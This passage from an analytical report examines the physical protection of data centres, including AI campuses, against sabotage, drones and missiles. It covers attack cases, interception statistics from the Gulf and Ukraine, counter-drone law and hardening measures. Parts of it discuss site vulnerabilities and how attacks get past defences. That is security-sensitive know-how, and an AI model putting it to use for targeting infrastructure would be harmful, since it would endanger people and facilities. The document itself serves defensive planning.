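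The Mesa case is the closest of these to an attack on an AI site. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of breaking into the substation and trying to fix a bomb to a circuit breaker. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges after police say he tried to* (2026) reports that he was badly burned and called the emergency services himself, and puts the damage at $150,000. His trial is due in March 2027. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* reports that officers came to check on a person in distress. It is unclear whether an alarm also sounded. If the charges are true, the fence did not keep him out, and his own injury stopped him rather than a guard.

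In 2021 the FBI stopped a plot to bomb a data centre. A member of the public had reported threatening posts on a militia forum in January, and the FBI traced them to Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan who hoped to take down about 70% of the internet by destroying an Amazon data centre in Virginia. An informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee, who gave him fake explosives, and agents arrested him on 8 April, according to Loudoun Now's *FBI* (2021). Infosecurity Magazine's *Texan Admits Data Center Bomb Plot* reports that he pleaded guilty that June.

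Pendley never got near the fence, so his case did not test how well Amazon guarded the building. It is also unclear whether he would have found real explosives without the FBI's informant. He greatly overestimated the damage he would cause, since a cloud company can lose a building without much of the internet going down, but such a false belief can still motivate an attack.

Opponents of data centres have also targeted building sites and people. In July 2026 activists threw balloons of corrosive liquid into a data-centre construction site in Amsterdam. The developer told reporters that the foundations were undamaged and the work was on schedule, according to 24tv.ua's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*. By early November, Dutch police had arrested hundreds of people and seized break-in tools after a protest against a Microsoft data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested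 after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Site fences do not protect a project's supporters at home. In April someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor, apparently because he had backed a data centre, according to Fortune (2026).

In July, burglars took about $100,000 worth of copper wire from a data-centre building site in Virginia, and police arrested three suspects the next day, according to *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center Construction* (Oladimeji, 2026).

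### How much weight to give a clean record

Ascierto and Traver wrote in March 2021, however, that the Uptime Institute had collected incident reports from data centres for 27 years without recording one outage caused by sabotage.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing has happened in *n* site-years (one site observed for one year), the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the institute's records covered 1,000 sites for all 27 years, the chance that sabotage stops a given site in a given year would probably be below 3/27,000, or one in 9,000. If each successful attack removed 200 megawatts for six months, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the expected loss would be at most 0.13 megawatt-months a year. It was 60 in that example, which assumed a 10% chance of attack.

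The record is limited evidence, partly because data centres report incidents to the institute voluntarily. Ascierto and Traver acknowledge that some of the many outages attributed to human error could have been unauthorised acts, and a careful insider's sabotage would probably be recorded as human error. They also think that good security explains part of the record. If so, cutting the guards because nothing has happened would be a mistake. The record also ends five years before the arguments over AI and electricity that motivated the arsonists in Berlin.

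Still, the pattern since 2021 fits it fairly well. News reports of the ground attacks described here mention no data centre that went down. An operator in a peaceful country should probably expect theft and attacks on nearby power lines more often than a bomb in the server hall. Backup generators help when power lines fail, whether because of arson or a storm.

### What operators spend

Dunton writes that companies building data centres often spend 5% or less of the construction budget on physical protection, and that major companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1%. An older rule of thumb was 1% to 1.5%. The association that published these figures represents companies that would profit if builders spent a larger share on protection.

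Dunton's breakdown of a typical budget covers land, buildings, power and cooling but not servers. Epoch AI estimates that these items cost about $12 billion per gigawatt, so 1% to 5% would be $120 million to $600 million per gigawatt, or about 0.3% to 1.6% of the cost of the whole site including servers.

A small share does not prove that a site is badly protected, because the cost of a fence depends on its length, not on the price of the chips inside. Dunton's examples of bad installation are more persuasive. Some data centres open before their perimeter systems work, and some have cameras mounted too high to recognise faces. Such a site may have spent its full security budget and still have almost no chance of detecting an intruder in time.

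### British and American guidance

Britain classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. The NPSA advises their owners to train staff to notice and report suspicious visitors, because intruders usually study a site before attacking it. It also tells builders to share sensitive design details only with people who need them and to keep them off public planning websites. Those details can show things that satellite images of the buildings don't, such as which door leads to the switchgear.

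Berlin's experience suggests that secrecy offers limited protection. The city's energy senator said the January arsonists had probably found their target in public data, but the Volcano Group claimed the cables were "not publicly documented". If the group is telling the truth, restricting access to planning records would not have stopped it.

In the United States, data-centre owners largely set their own security requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported in late April that the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new requirements specific to data centres. The FBI had increased its contact with operators, but a partial government shutdown had halted work by the federal cyber and infrastructure security agency, CISA, on how data-centre failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare.

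After Metcalf, American regulators required security plans for substations whose loss could destabilise the wider grid. Many substations that feed a single data centre probably fall below that threshold, so their protection depends on the utility and its customer. Some data-centre companies now build their own substations, which lets them decide how strong the walls are and how quickly a guard can get there.

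Some former officials and industry insiders told Bloomberg Government that data centres should perhaps have security closer to that of nuclear plants. The largest AI campuses can afford the guards. But guards at a nuclear plant are there to stop people on the ground, and a drone can fly over the fence. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that technology companies have robust security operations but no armies or air defences of their own.

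## Air defence against drones and missiles

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft, drones and missiles and stopping them before they reach their targets. Armed forces do nearly all of it, so a data centre's protection against air attack depends mostly on where the government puts its radars and interceptors (missiles, drones or shells that destroy an incoming weapon in flight).

The weapons that threaten a data centre differ greatly in speed. A one-way attack drone carries explosives and destroys itself when it hits its target. The best-known type, the Iranian Shahed-136, flies low at roughly 180 kilometres per hour, about as fast as a light aircraft. Most cruise missiles also fly low, but at close to the speed of an airliner. A ballistic missile climbs very high and then falls at more than a kilometre per second, so defenders may have only a few minutes between launch and impact.

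### From detection to debris

Radar covers the widest area, but the Earth's curvature hides a drone flying at 50 metres from a ground radar more than about 40 kilometres away. Hills and buildings often hide it until it is closer. Microphones, cameras and radio receivers fill some of the gaps. The receivers detect the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which a drone on a pre-programmed route may not have.

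Once a sensor has detected an object, the defenders have to identify it. It could be an attack drone, a hobbyist's drone, a police helicopter or a flock of birds. Waiting for a clear camera image leaves them less time to respond, but if they fire too early, they may hit an aircraft with people on board.

The crew then chooses a weapon and, in most countries, needs permission to use it. Suppose a site's radar detects a drone 15 kilometres away, flying at three kilometres a minute. It will arrive in five minutes. If identification and permission take two minutes, the drone is nine kilometres away when the crew launches an interceptor drone that flies at 300 kilometres per hour. The two meet about 5.6 kilometres from the site, which leaves time to launch another interceptor if the first misses. If identification and permission take four minutes, they meet less than two kilometres from the site,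 and a miss leaves under 40 seconds before the drone arrives.

An interceptor either hits the drone or missile or explodes beside it. Jamming drowns out a drone's radio link or the satellite signals it uses to navigate. The drone may then land, turn back, crash or fly on in roughly the same direction. Jamming has little effect on a drone that navigates by camera or by sensors that track its own movement.

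An intercepted drone or missile can still do damage, because its wreckage falls to the ground and its explosives may still go off. Debris from an interception over Dubai hit a car and killed a person in March 2026, according to SceneNow's *UAE Intercepts 16 Missiles & 113 Drones on March 8th* (2026). Debris could also hit a data centre's outdoor cooling units and transformers, so its operator has good reason to want interceptions several kilometres away.

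### Missiles, guns, interceptor drones, jammers and lasers

The missile prices in this table are estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, reported in Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026). The price of a gun round is calculated from ammunition totals in *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The other figures are rough orders of magnitude. Magazine depth is the number of interceptors a defence can fire before it needs resupply.

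| Defence | Main targets | Range | Cost per shot | Magazine depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large missiles | Ballistic and cruise missiles, aircraft | Tens of kilometres to about 200 | $4 million (Patriot), $12 million (THAAD) | Dozens per battery, slow to replace |
| Guns | Drones, some missiles at close range | 1–4 km | About $50 a round, often hundreds of rounds per target | Large stocks, but each gun has to reload |
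| Interceptor drones | Slow drones | A few kilometres to a few tens | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | As many as the site stores |
| Jammers | Drones that need radio or satellite signals | A few kilometres | Almost nothing | Unlimited while the power lasts |
| Lasers | Drones | A few kilometres in clear air | A few dollars of electricity | Unlimited while power and cooling last |

Patriot and THAAD are American systems that can stop ballistic missiles. None of the cheaper defences in the table can replace them in that role, although a few guns can hit a missile in its last seconds. Many more defences work against drones. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the Gulf states generally saved their Patriots for missiles and sent helicopters, aircraft and short-range ground defences against drones. The United States also has small interceptors designed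 for drones, such as Coyote and the guided rocket APKWS.

A laser doesn't run out of ammunition, but it can stop only a limited number of drones in a given time because the beam has to stay on one spot on each drone until it burns through. If a laser reaches three kilometres and needs five seconds per drone, it can stop at most 12 drones in the minute they take to cross that distance. If 40 arrive together, other weapons have to stop at least 28 of them. Fog and dust also weaken the beam.

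Guns react quickly but protect a very small area. A campus several kilometres across might need guns on every side, each with its own crew. Defenders therefore build layers, with missiles or aircraft further out and guns or jammers close to the site.

### Calculating how many get through

A leaker is an incoming weapon that gets through the defence. If *n* weapons attack, each shot has a chance *p* of destroying its target, and the defenders fire *k* independent shots at each weapon, then

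**Expected leakers = n(1 − p)^k**

The formula works because a weapon gets through only if every shot at it misses. Suppose 40 drones attack and the defenders fire two interceptors at each, with an 80% chance of success per shot. One shot misses with a probability of 0.2, so both miss with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The defenders fire 80 interceptors and should expect 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 drones to get through.

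Although this defence stops 96% of drones on average, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 40 gets through, because the chance of stopping all 40 is 0.96^40, or about 20%.

If the defenders have only 60 interceptors, the order in which they fire matters a great deal:

| Firing plan | Interceptors used | Expected leakers |
|---|---|---|
| Two at every drone | 80 | 1.6 |
| Two at each drone until none are left | 60 | 11.2 |
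| One at every drone, then a second at half of them | 60 | 4.8 |
| One at every drone, then a second only at survivors | About 48 | 1.6 |

If a crew fires in pairs until its interceptors run out, ten drones are never shot at and all ten get through. The first shot at a drone has an 80% chance of stopping it, while a second adds only 16 percentage points because the first has usually stopped it already. A crew that is short of interceptors should therefore fire once at every drone before firing a second shot at any of them.

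The last plan, which soldiers call shoot-look-shoot, is the best of the four. It stops as many drones as the first plan with about 32 fewer interceptors, because the crew doesn't fire again at drones it has already destroyed. Slow drones often leave enough time between shots for this plan, but ballistic missiles often don't, so crews tend to fire two or more interceptors at a missile without waiting to see whether the first one hits.

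### When one fault spoils every shot

The formula assumes that one miss doesn't make the next one more likely. This assumption fails if all the shots depend on the same radar, software or crew. CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates* reports that Iran destroyed a THAAD radar, which can cost roughly $500 million and which the battery needs to shoot down missiles. Without the radar, firing a second interceptor won't help.

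Suppose that the radar in the earlier example is out of action on one night in ten, when every shot misses, and that 89% of shots succeed on the other nights. The average success rate is still 80%. With two shots at each drone, the defenders can expect about 0.5 drones to get through on a good night and 40 on a bad one, an average of 4.4 compared with 1.6 in the earlier example. The chance that at least one drone gets through on a given night nevertheless falls from 80% to about 45%, because this defence does better than the original on the nine nights in ten when the radar works.

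More interceptors would hardly help. A third shot at every drone would use another 40 interceptors and lower the average from 4.4 to about 4.0. A backup radar that halved the number of bad nights would lower it to about 2.5.

Iran damaged at least a dozen American and allied radars and satellite terminals in the first weeks of the war, according to the RUSI commentary. *Over 5000 munitions shot in the first 96 hours* (2026), an analysis from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, says this left defenders to choose between letting more missiles and drones through and firing more interceptors at each one.

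Shots are also linked if some drones are harder to hit than others. If four of the 40 fly behind a ridge where no sensor can detect them, those four will get through no matter how many interceptors the crew has. The link can occasionally help the defenders, for example if a crew corrects an aiming error after its first miss.

### Interception rates in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates published the most useful figures of the Gulf war because, for about the first ten days, it reported both how many weapons it detected and how many it intercepted. All the numbers below come from its Ministry of Defence. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, gives the count for the first day, and Janes (2026) gives the total to 3 March. The Peninsula's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026) covers 10 March alone, and Aletihad (2026) gives the total to that date.

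| Period (2026) | Drones detected | Drones intercepted | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 209 | 195 | 93% | Binnie |
| 28 February to 3 March | 812 | 755 | 93% | Janes |
| 8 March | 117 | 113 | 97% | SceneNow |
| 10 March | 35 | 26 | 74% | The Peninsula |
| 28 February to 10 March | 1,475 | 1,385 | 94% | Aletihad |

Over the same period the UAE detected 262 ballistic missiles. It destroyed 241, while 19 fell into the sea and two struck its territory. The interception rate is 92% if the missiles that fell into the sea count as failures and 99% if they are excluded. Both calculations are defensible, since the defenders may have left alone any missile clearly going to miss.

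These rates could well be roughly right, but a ministry at war has reason to exaggerate them, both to reassure its public and to discourage the enemy. CSIS says that the United States had not independently verified them. It also thinks the Gulf states' totals may include American interceptions, in which case they overstate what those states could do alone. The ministry counted only the drones it detected, so the published rate could be too high if its sensors missed any.

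By April the UAE had changed its wording, and the ministry no longer published separate figures for successes and failures. On 6 April it said it had "engaged" 519 ballistic missiles and 2,210 drones, according to The Tribune's *UAE intercepts 12 ballistic missiles 2 cruise missiles 19 UAVs* (2026). To engage a weapon means to fire at it, whether or not the shot succeeds. *UAE air defences intercept twelve ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles* (Borbon, 2026) gives the same totals as interceptions, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the UAE had stopped every weapon.

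Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published the number of weapons they intercepted but not the number launched at them, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from their reports. Bahrain's rate would be useful to know because Amazon's site there was damaged.

General Caine said US forces had intercepted more than 1,700 Iranian ballistic missiles and one-way drones in the six weeks before the ceasefire, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. Adding this figure to the Gulf states' totals might count some interceptions twice.

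The falling number of launches also helped the defence. The UAE reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days, then 9, 12 and 3 over the next three days, according to Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* (2026), a newsletter post by the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann. He attributes the drop mainly to American and Israeli attacks on Iran's launchers. A country that cannot strike its enemy's launchers may run out of interceptors sooner.

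### Comparing the Gulf with Ukraine

According to CSIS, some Gulf states claim interception rates of 80% to 90%, which is about the best that Ukraine has achieved, and only when it had enough air defence systems. Ukraine faces larger attacks than the Gulf states, and for much longer. Russia has routinely launched as many as 700 drones and missiles a day, while Iran kept up that level for perhaps two or three days. At an interception rate of 90%, 70 out of 700 would still get through.

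Ukraine's air force publishes the daily counts behind most of these interception rates. It counts drones diverted by jamming together with those it shoots down, and many of the Russian drones are decoys. A high rate therefore doesn't show how many armed drones got through.

Ukraine has become good at stopping Shahed drones cheaply but still struggles against ballistic missiles, according to The Economist's *$6m fireworks*. Ukraine's defence ministry estimated that defenders in the Gulf had fired 800 of the newest Patriot interceptors by the third day, which the magazine finds plausible. Ukraine had used a similar number in four years, including an older type of Patriot.

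According to the RUSI commentary, Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf thought that the defenders there were firing carelessly. The Economist's explanation is less critical of the Gulf defenders. Ukraine has always been short of Patriots, so it has had to let through some missiles that a richer defender would have fired at. The two explanations are compatible, but The Economist's suggests that Ukraine fires sparingly partly because it has no choice.

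### Why one site can suffer while the country does well

Two direct hits damaged two Amazon buildings in the UAE in early March, when the country's interception rate for drones was 93%. The defence ministry counted 57 drones that had fallen inside the country by 3 March. A drone that falls in the desert lowers the national rate as much as one that hits a server hall.

Defences also vary from place to place. Suppose an enemy launches 200 drones at a country in one night. It sends 180 at cities and air bases, where strong defences stop 95% of them, and 20 at a data centre, where weaker defences stop 40%. The country intercepts 171 + 8 = 179 drones, a national rate of almost 90%, but 12 of the 20 drones aimed at the data centre get through, which may be more than enough to shut it down.

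A national interception rate also obscures days when a larger share of drones gets through. On 10 March the UAE stopped only 26 of 35 drones, and the nine that fell inside the country barely affected the cumulative rate. Gulf security officials could reasonably call the defence a success even if the owner of a damaged building disagreed.

An owner needs to know how many drones and missiles are likely to get past air defences and reach its site. This depends on how many the enemy aims there and which defences are close enough to respond. Governments rarely publish either piece of information, and doing so would help the attacker, so the owner probably has to ask for a confidential briefing.

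### What each interception costs

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one weapon, divided by what the attacker spends to send it. *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026), an investor's commentary, puts the price of many drones below $50,000. If a defender fires two $4 million Patriot missiles at a $50,000 drone, the ratio is 160. If it fires eight, which the RUSI commentary describes as unsustainable, the ratio is 640. If it uses two interceptor drones instead, at an assumed $10,000 each, the ratio is 0.4.

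Shooting down a drone can be worth the expense even when the interceptors cost far more than the drone. At $38 million per megawatt, a drone that destroys ten megawatts of a large campus does about $380 million of damage, while eight Patriot missiles cost $32 million. A stronger objection to firing them is that they would no longer be available when a ballistic missile arrives.

The RUSI commentary estimates that the coalition in the Gulf fired about 509,500 gun rounds in the first 16 days of the war, at a cost of around $25 million. The missile interceptors cost at least $19 billion. The commentary therefore recommends more guns and other cheap defences against drones, but warns that gun ammunition and missiles compete for the same explosives factories.

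The CBO's figure for missile interceptors is lower, at $13.1 billion for the whole period to 1 August. It covers only American interceptors, whereas the RUSI commentary's figure includes those of allies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* cites a news report in which US officials put the number used at about 1,700 Patriots, 200 THAADs and 150 ship-launched Standard Missiles. At the CBO's prices, these would cost between $10 billion and $13 billion, depending on which Standard Missiles were used. The CBO's estimate is therefore plausible, even though the Pentagon did not answer the CBO's questions.

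The number of interceptors used per missile is much less certain. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology* collects reported figures from earlier fighting, which range from 1.1 per Iranian missile in June 2025 to 2.3 at al-Udeid air base in Qatar, where US forces fired 30 Patriots at 13 missiles. Hoffmann assumes 2.5 for the UAE in 2026, which implies that the defenders there used about 410 interceptors in two days.

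### Running out of interceptors

Hoffmann estimates that if the UAE supplied half of those 410 interceptors and American units the rest, the UAE used 20% to 40% of its own stock in two days. At that pace, it would have nearly run out within about a week. The estimate is very uncertain because the size of the stock is secret and he had to infer it from approved purchases.

CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* notes that warships cannot reload missiles such as the Standard Missile at sea, so a destroyer that has fired all its interceptors must return to port. The site it was protecting loses that cover until the ship comes back or another replaces it.

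The CBO estimates that the United States has used between half and two-thirds of its stock of certain interceptors since June 2025, and that rebuilding could take at least five years. In August, Winkie and Cohen reported for CNN that CSIS estimated fewer than 827 Patriot interceptors and fewer than 278 THAAD interceptors were left. Three people familiar with Pentagon data told them these estimates were close to internal figures. At two interceptors per incoming missile, 827 Patriots could engage about 410 missiles. The UAE alone reported engaging 537 by 8 April, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences engage 17 ballistic missiles, 35 UAVs* (2026).

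President Trump and the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, dispute that there is a shortage. Cooper said in an interview that he was "not concerned at all". But CBS News reports that the Pentagon's own acquisition office found "strategic inventory shortfalls", and officials have an obvious reason not to disclose a shortage during a war. The independent estimates seem more credible.

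However, some early warnings were too pessimistic. In March the RUSI commentary estimated that the United States was about a month or less from running out of THAAD interceptors. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reported that about 250 remained in July, after a ceasefire and a second round of fighting. Iran had fired less often than in the first days, which gave the defenders more time.

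More money would not quickly end the shortage of interceptors. Hoffmann reports that Lockheed Martin plans to raise production of its newest Patriot interceptor from roughly 600 to 2,000 a year by 2030. He estimates that a new customer would wait 1.5 to 2.5 years for delivery. A technology company could probably afford a few dozen Patriot interceptors, if a government let it buy them, but it would still have to wait behind several armies. Interceptor drones are easier to mass-produce, and having more of them would at least let defenders save the large missiles for targets that nothing else can stop.

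### Who may stop a drone in the United States

In peacetime, the owner of an American data centre has no clear right to bring down a drone above its roof. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, which makes shooting one down legally risky, and generally bans private companies from using jammers. Two bills before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), both state that owners "lack clear statutory authority" to detect, track and stop drones independently, and would give them that authority.

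Until December 2025, only federal agencies, such as the Defense Department and the FBI, had explicit power to shoot down or disrupt drones, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed that month as part of the annual defence bill, extended this power to state and local police. DroneXL (2025) reports that officers who have completed federal training may disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat to a covered site, which can include critical infrastructure, but they may use only approved technology.

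An interim federal rule defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on the country. A data centre that serves hospitals or the armed forces has a strong case for qualifying, but one that trains a chatbot might have a weaker case. Its owner would be wise to settle with the local police whether it qualifies before a drone incident occurs.

Few police forces can use the new power yet. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, report that one FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama, does all the training and that only 46 agencies had trained staff by July 2026. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. Crenshaw and Roberti write for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants more training sites, which the rule allows the attorney general to approve.

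Even a trained officer is unlikely to help unless he is already at the site with his equipment. A drone that appears 15 kilometres away arrives in five minutes, while a patrol car may need ten. Companies may therefore want permanent police posts at their largest campuses, or the right to stop drones themselves.

Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, a law firm's summary, says that federal agencies must report to Congress on how owners might get counter-drone powers if the police cannot protect them. C-UAS Hub's *NDAA expands C-UAS authorities for state and local law enforcement*, written just before the act became law, says that the report is due one year after enactment, which would be December 2026, and that the police powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them.

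The main argument against giving companies these powers is that a mistake can endanger people unconnected to the site. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) explains that jamming can disrupt the radar, radio and satellite navigation of passing airliners. A bullet or a falling drone can also hit a neighbour's house. On 9 November 2026 five federal departments agreed to coordinate tests of counter-drone equipment with the aviation and communications regulators, but they did not publish the agreement.

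According to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*, the aviation regulator will assess the risks of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict the airspace around them. It has completed a safety assessment of a Pentagon laser. These checks make regulators more likely to eventually allow similar equipment near a data centre, but they don't give the data centre's owner permission to use it.

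### European rules

Laws on bringing down drones differ across Europe, but the power to do so has traditionally belonged to the state. In October 2025 the German cabinet approved a draft law to let the federal police shoot down drones. Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) reports that some utilities have asked for permission to shoot drones down themselves and that some governments are starting to grant companies such powers.

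Reuters interviewed more than 30 executives, officials and drone experts and found that the technology was maturing faster than the rules on who may use it. In some countries it is also unclear who may order a response. At the hypothetical site, waiting two more minutes for permission cut the interception distance from 5.6 kilometres to less than two. A company that can legally own an interceptor but must call a ministry before each launch may gain very little from it.

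The new powers are for electricity companies and other operators of critical infrastructure, so a data centre may have to show that it qualifies as critical infrastructure. British data centres already have that status, but it does not by itself allow an owner to use a jammer or shoot down a drone.

### What operators can buy

Some suppliers now market interceptors to data centres. In August 2026 the San Francisco start-up Impact Drones announced two models that wait in sealed containers at the site, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). When the site's sensors identify a threat, a drone launches automatically through the container's lid. The smaller model, Hunter, has four propellers and is for slow, low-flying drones. The larger, Sable, has a jet engine and can chase faster ones. Both navigate by camera, so they should keep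 working when someone jams satellite signals.

The company planned trial deliveries for the third quarter of 2026. Its system suits the short time available because it launches automatically, without anyone having to reach a launcher. But automatic launch makes misidentification a more serious risk, and an American data centre that bought the system would still lack clear authority to launch it.

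European infrastructure companies are potential customers for the jammers and interceptor drones that suppliers test at Brétigny-sur-Orge, a former flight-test base south of Paris, but they may have to compete with governments for them. The head of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force expects the American market to reach $30 billion a year by 2030 and believes demand already exceeds supply, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Counter-Drone Task Force Director Sees $30 Billion Annual Market By 2030*.

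For now, sensors are easier to buy than weapons because cameras and radar raise fewer legal problems, although American owners may need legal advice before they intercept a drone's radio signals. Five minutes' warning is enough to call the police and move staff away from outer walls and fuel tanks.

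## Hardening, burial and repair

Once a drone gets past the air defences, the loss depends on what it hits and how quickly the owner can replace it. Passive defence can limit the damage and shorten the time needed for replacement. Owners can use it without permission to shoot at drones, and much of it is ordinary building work.

### Distance, screens and concrete

A blast weakens quickly as it spreads, so distance is the simplest protection. Engineers use a rule called cube-root scaling, under which a bomb eight times as large produces the same pressure at twice the distance. Vehicle barriers 100 metres from the server halls therefore greatly weaken the blast that reaches the halls from a car bomb, but they don't protect against a drone that explodes on the roof.

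A net or metal screen a few metres in front of equipment may tangle a drone or set it off before it gets there. Ukraine puts such screens in front of concrete shelters at its substations. Serhii Sukhomlyn, whose agency builds many of the shelters, told 112.ua that drones had damaged a screen but left the concrete behind it intact. He also said that Shahed warheads had grown from 40–50 kilograms to as much as 90. Under the cube-root rule, a screen has to stand about 26% further out to offset a doubling in warhead weight. A bigger problem is that each hit can leave a hole, which somebody has to mend before the next attack.

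Screens let fragments through, so the equipment also needs walls of sandbags, rock-filled wire cages (gabions) or concrete. Walls leave it open from above, and a strong roof is hard to add later. Concrete half a metre thick weighs about 1.2 tonnes per square metre, several times what a light steel roof can usually carry. Covering a hall of 20,000 square metres would take 24,000 tonnes, so the owner of an existing hall would probably have to build a separate structure around it, and a large missile might still get through.

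Dividing a data centre into compartments limits how far damage spreads. If each hall has its own power, cooling and fire walls, a fire in one need not stop the others. The October strikes shut down Yandex's sites in Sasovo and Vladimir completely but only several modules in Kaluga, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Compartments may explain the difference, or the drones may have hit less important parts of the Kaluga site.

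Smoke can get around fire walls through air ducts. Specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) thought soot might have reached Yandex's supercomputers through cooling systems that draw in outside air, and that cleaning could take months. Dampers that close the air intakes during a fire are a cheap precaution, but staff then have to switch off the computers to keep them from overheating.

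Outdoor equipment is hard to enclose because it has to get rid of heat. A transformer can stand in a concrete box with openings for air and cables. Cooling towers need far more air, so side walls and an overhead net may be the most an owner can add without reducing their cooling capacity.

### The Pentagon's guide

On 30 January 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, published a three-page guide called *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure*. It is for local authorities and site managers who have no special counter-drone equipment, and it groups its advice under the words "Harden, Obscure, Perimeter".

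Hardening means putting obstacles in a drone's way. The task force suggests concrete walls and stronger roofs for critical systems, nets or tensioned cables over entrances and power equipment, and fishing line in small areas. It advises owners to protect a few places rather than enclose a whole site. SlashGear's *Camo, Nets &amp; More* compares such barriers to the outer layer soldiers use on bases to set off mortar shells early.

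Obscuring means making the important parts harder to see or recognise, with temporary walls, camouflage nets and decoys. One photograph in the guide shows tents over a data centre's backup generators.

The perimeter advice is to find the drone's pilot, who often stands one to three miles away. Guards should patrol car parks and high ground outside the fence and look for people with controllers or unusual antennas. A three-mile radius covers about 73 square kilometres, so a site's own guards could watch only the most likely spots and would need help from the police.

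These measures suit small drones with a pilot nearby. The task force thinks modest obstacles can deter "low-cost, consumer-grade drones", which is plausible, but the guide gives no test results or recommended wall thicknesses. An attacker can launch a Shahed from hundreds of kilometres away and program it with coordinates, so there is no pilot to find near the fence. A tent does little to hide a generator from an attacker who has older satellite images of the site.

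Decoys have a similar limit, because it is easier to imitate a piece of equipment than a whole data centre. A fake transformer is cheap and might divert a drone that chooses its target by camera. A convincing fake data centre would need to be enormous and give off heat. It would also be hard to keep secret, since journalists would probably notice that no company had announced it.

Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens. Antoniuk reports that the oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that many such defences could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris.

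### Ukraine's concrete shelters

Ukraine's power grid has provided the best-documented test of passive defence. Russia began mass attacks on the grid's high-voltage substations in October 2022. A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so Ukraine reserved the strongest protection for autotransformers, the large units that link lines of different voltages and are hard to replace.

Most of the figures in this table come from *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news site Business Censor. The number of Level I sites comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025). The dollar amounts use an exchange rate of 42 hryvnias to the dollar.

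| Level | Construction | Purpose | Cost | Progress by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions | Stop fragments | No separate figure | 90 facilities |
| II | Concrete structure around each autotransformer | Withstand attack drones | About $3 million per transformer at the grid operator Ukrenergo; $5–12 million at the state Restoration Agency | 69 autotransformers moved in and connected, one later destroyed |
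| III | Very large permanent structure | Withstand direct hits by single missiles | Contracts average over $100 million each | None finished |

The Level II shelters have protected transformers well. A parliamentary commission recorded only one case in which a missile pierced a finished shelter and destroyed the transformer inside. Ukraine lost several more transformers in late 2024 at sites where the concrete was incomplete. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that some shelters had survived up to 20 Shahed hits, according to the news agency UNN. He has an interest in praising the programme, but the findings of the commission, which was very critical of how the government spent the money, also suggest that the shelters work.

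It is less clear how well the shelters resist missiles, because the published accounts do not give the number of direct hits. The IEA credits the shelters and air defence together with repelling some attacks. Some of the transformers may have survived because few missiles reached them.

Ukrenergo's former head, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, argued in November 2025 that the shelters already covered enough transformers to supply all or nearly all of Ukraine's consumption. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters* (2025) reports his figures that over 70 of 160 to 180 transformers were sheltered, and that all the transformers together had a capacity of two to three times consumption. If the sheltered ones are of average size, they could carry about 80% to 125% of consumption, so his claim is reasonable.

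Ukrainians still had power cuts, because Russia also attacked parts of the system that had no concrete around them. In autumn 2025 it hit power plants, railway substations and small regional substations, and a strike on 8 November shut down both plants the state company Centrenergo still controlled. The attacks were also larger. Kudrytskyi said Russia now sent 400 Shaheds in one night, as many as it had sent against energy sites in the whole winter of 2022–23.

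Sukhomlyn estimates that enclosing one large thermal power plant would take about five years. Ukrenergo has also begun to put concrete around the control equipment at its substations. A data-centre owner who shelters the transformers but leaves the switchgear in the open could still lose power in an attack, since the site needs both.

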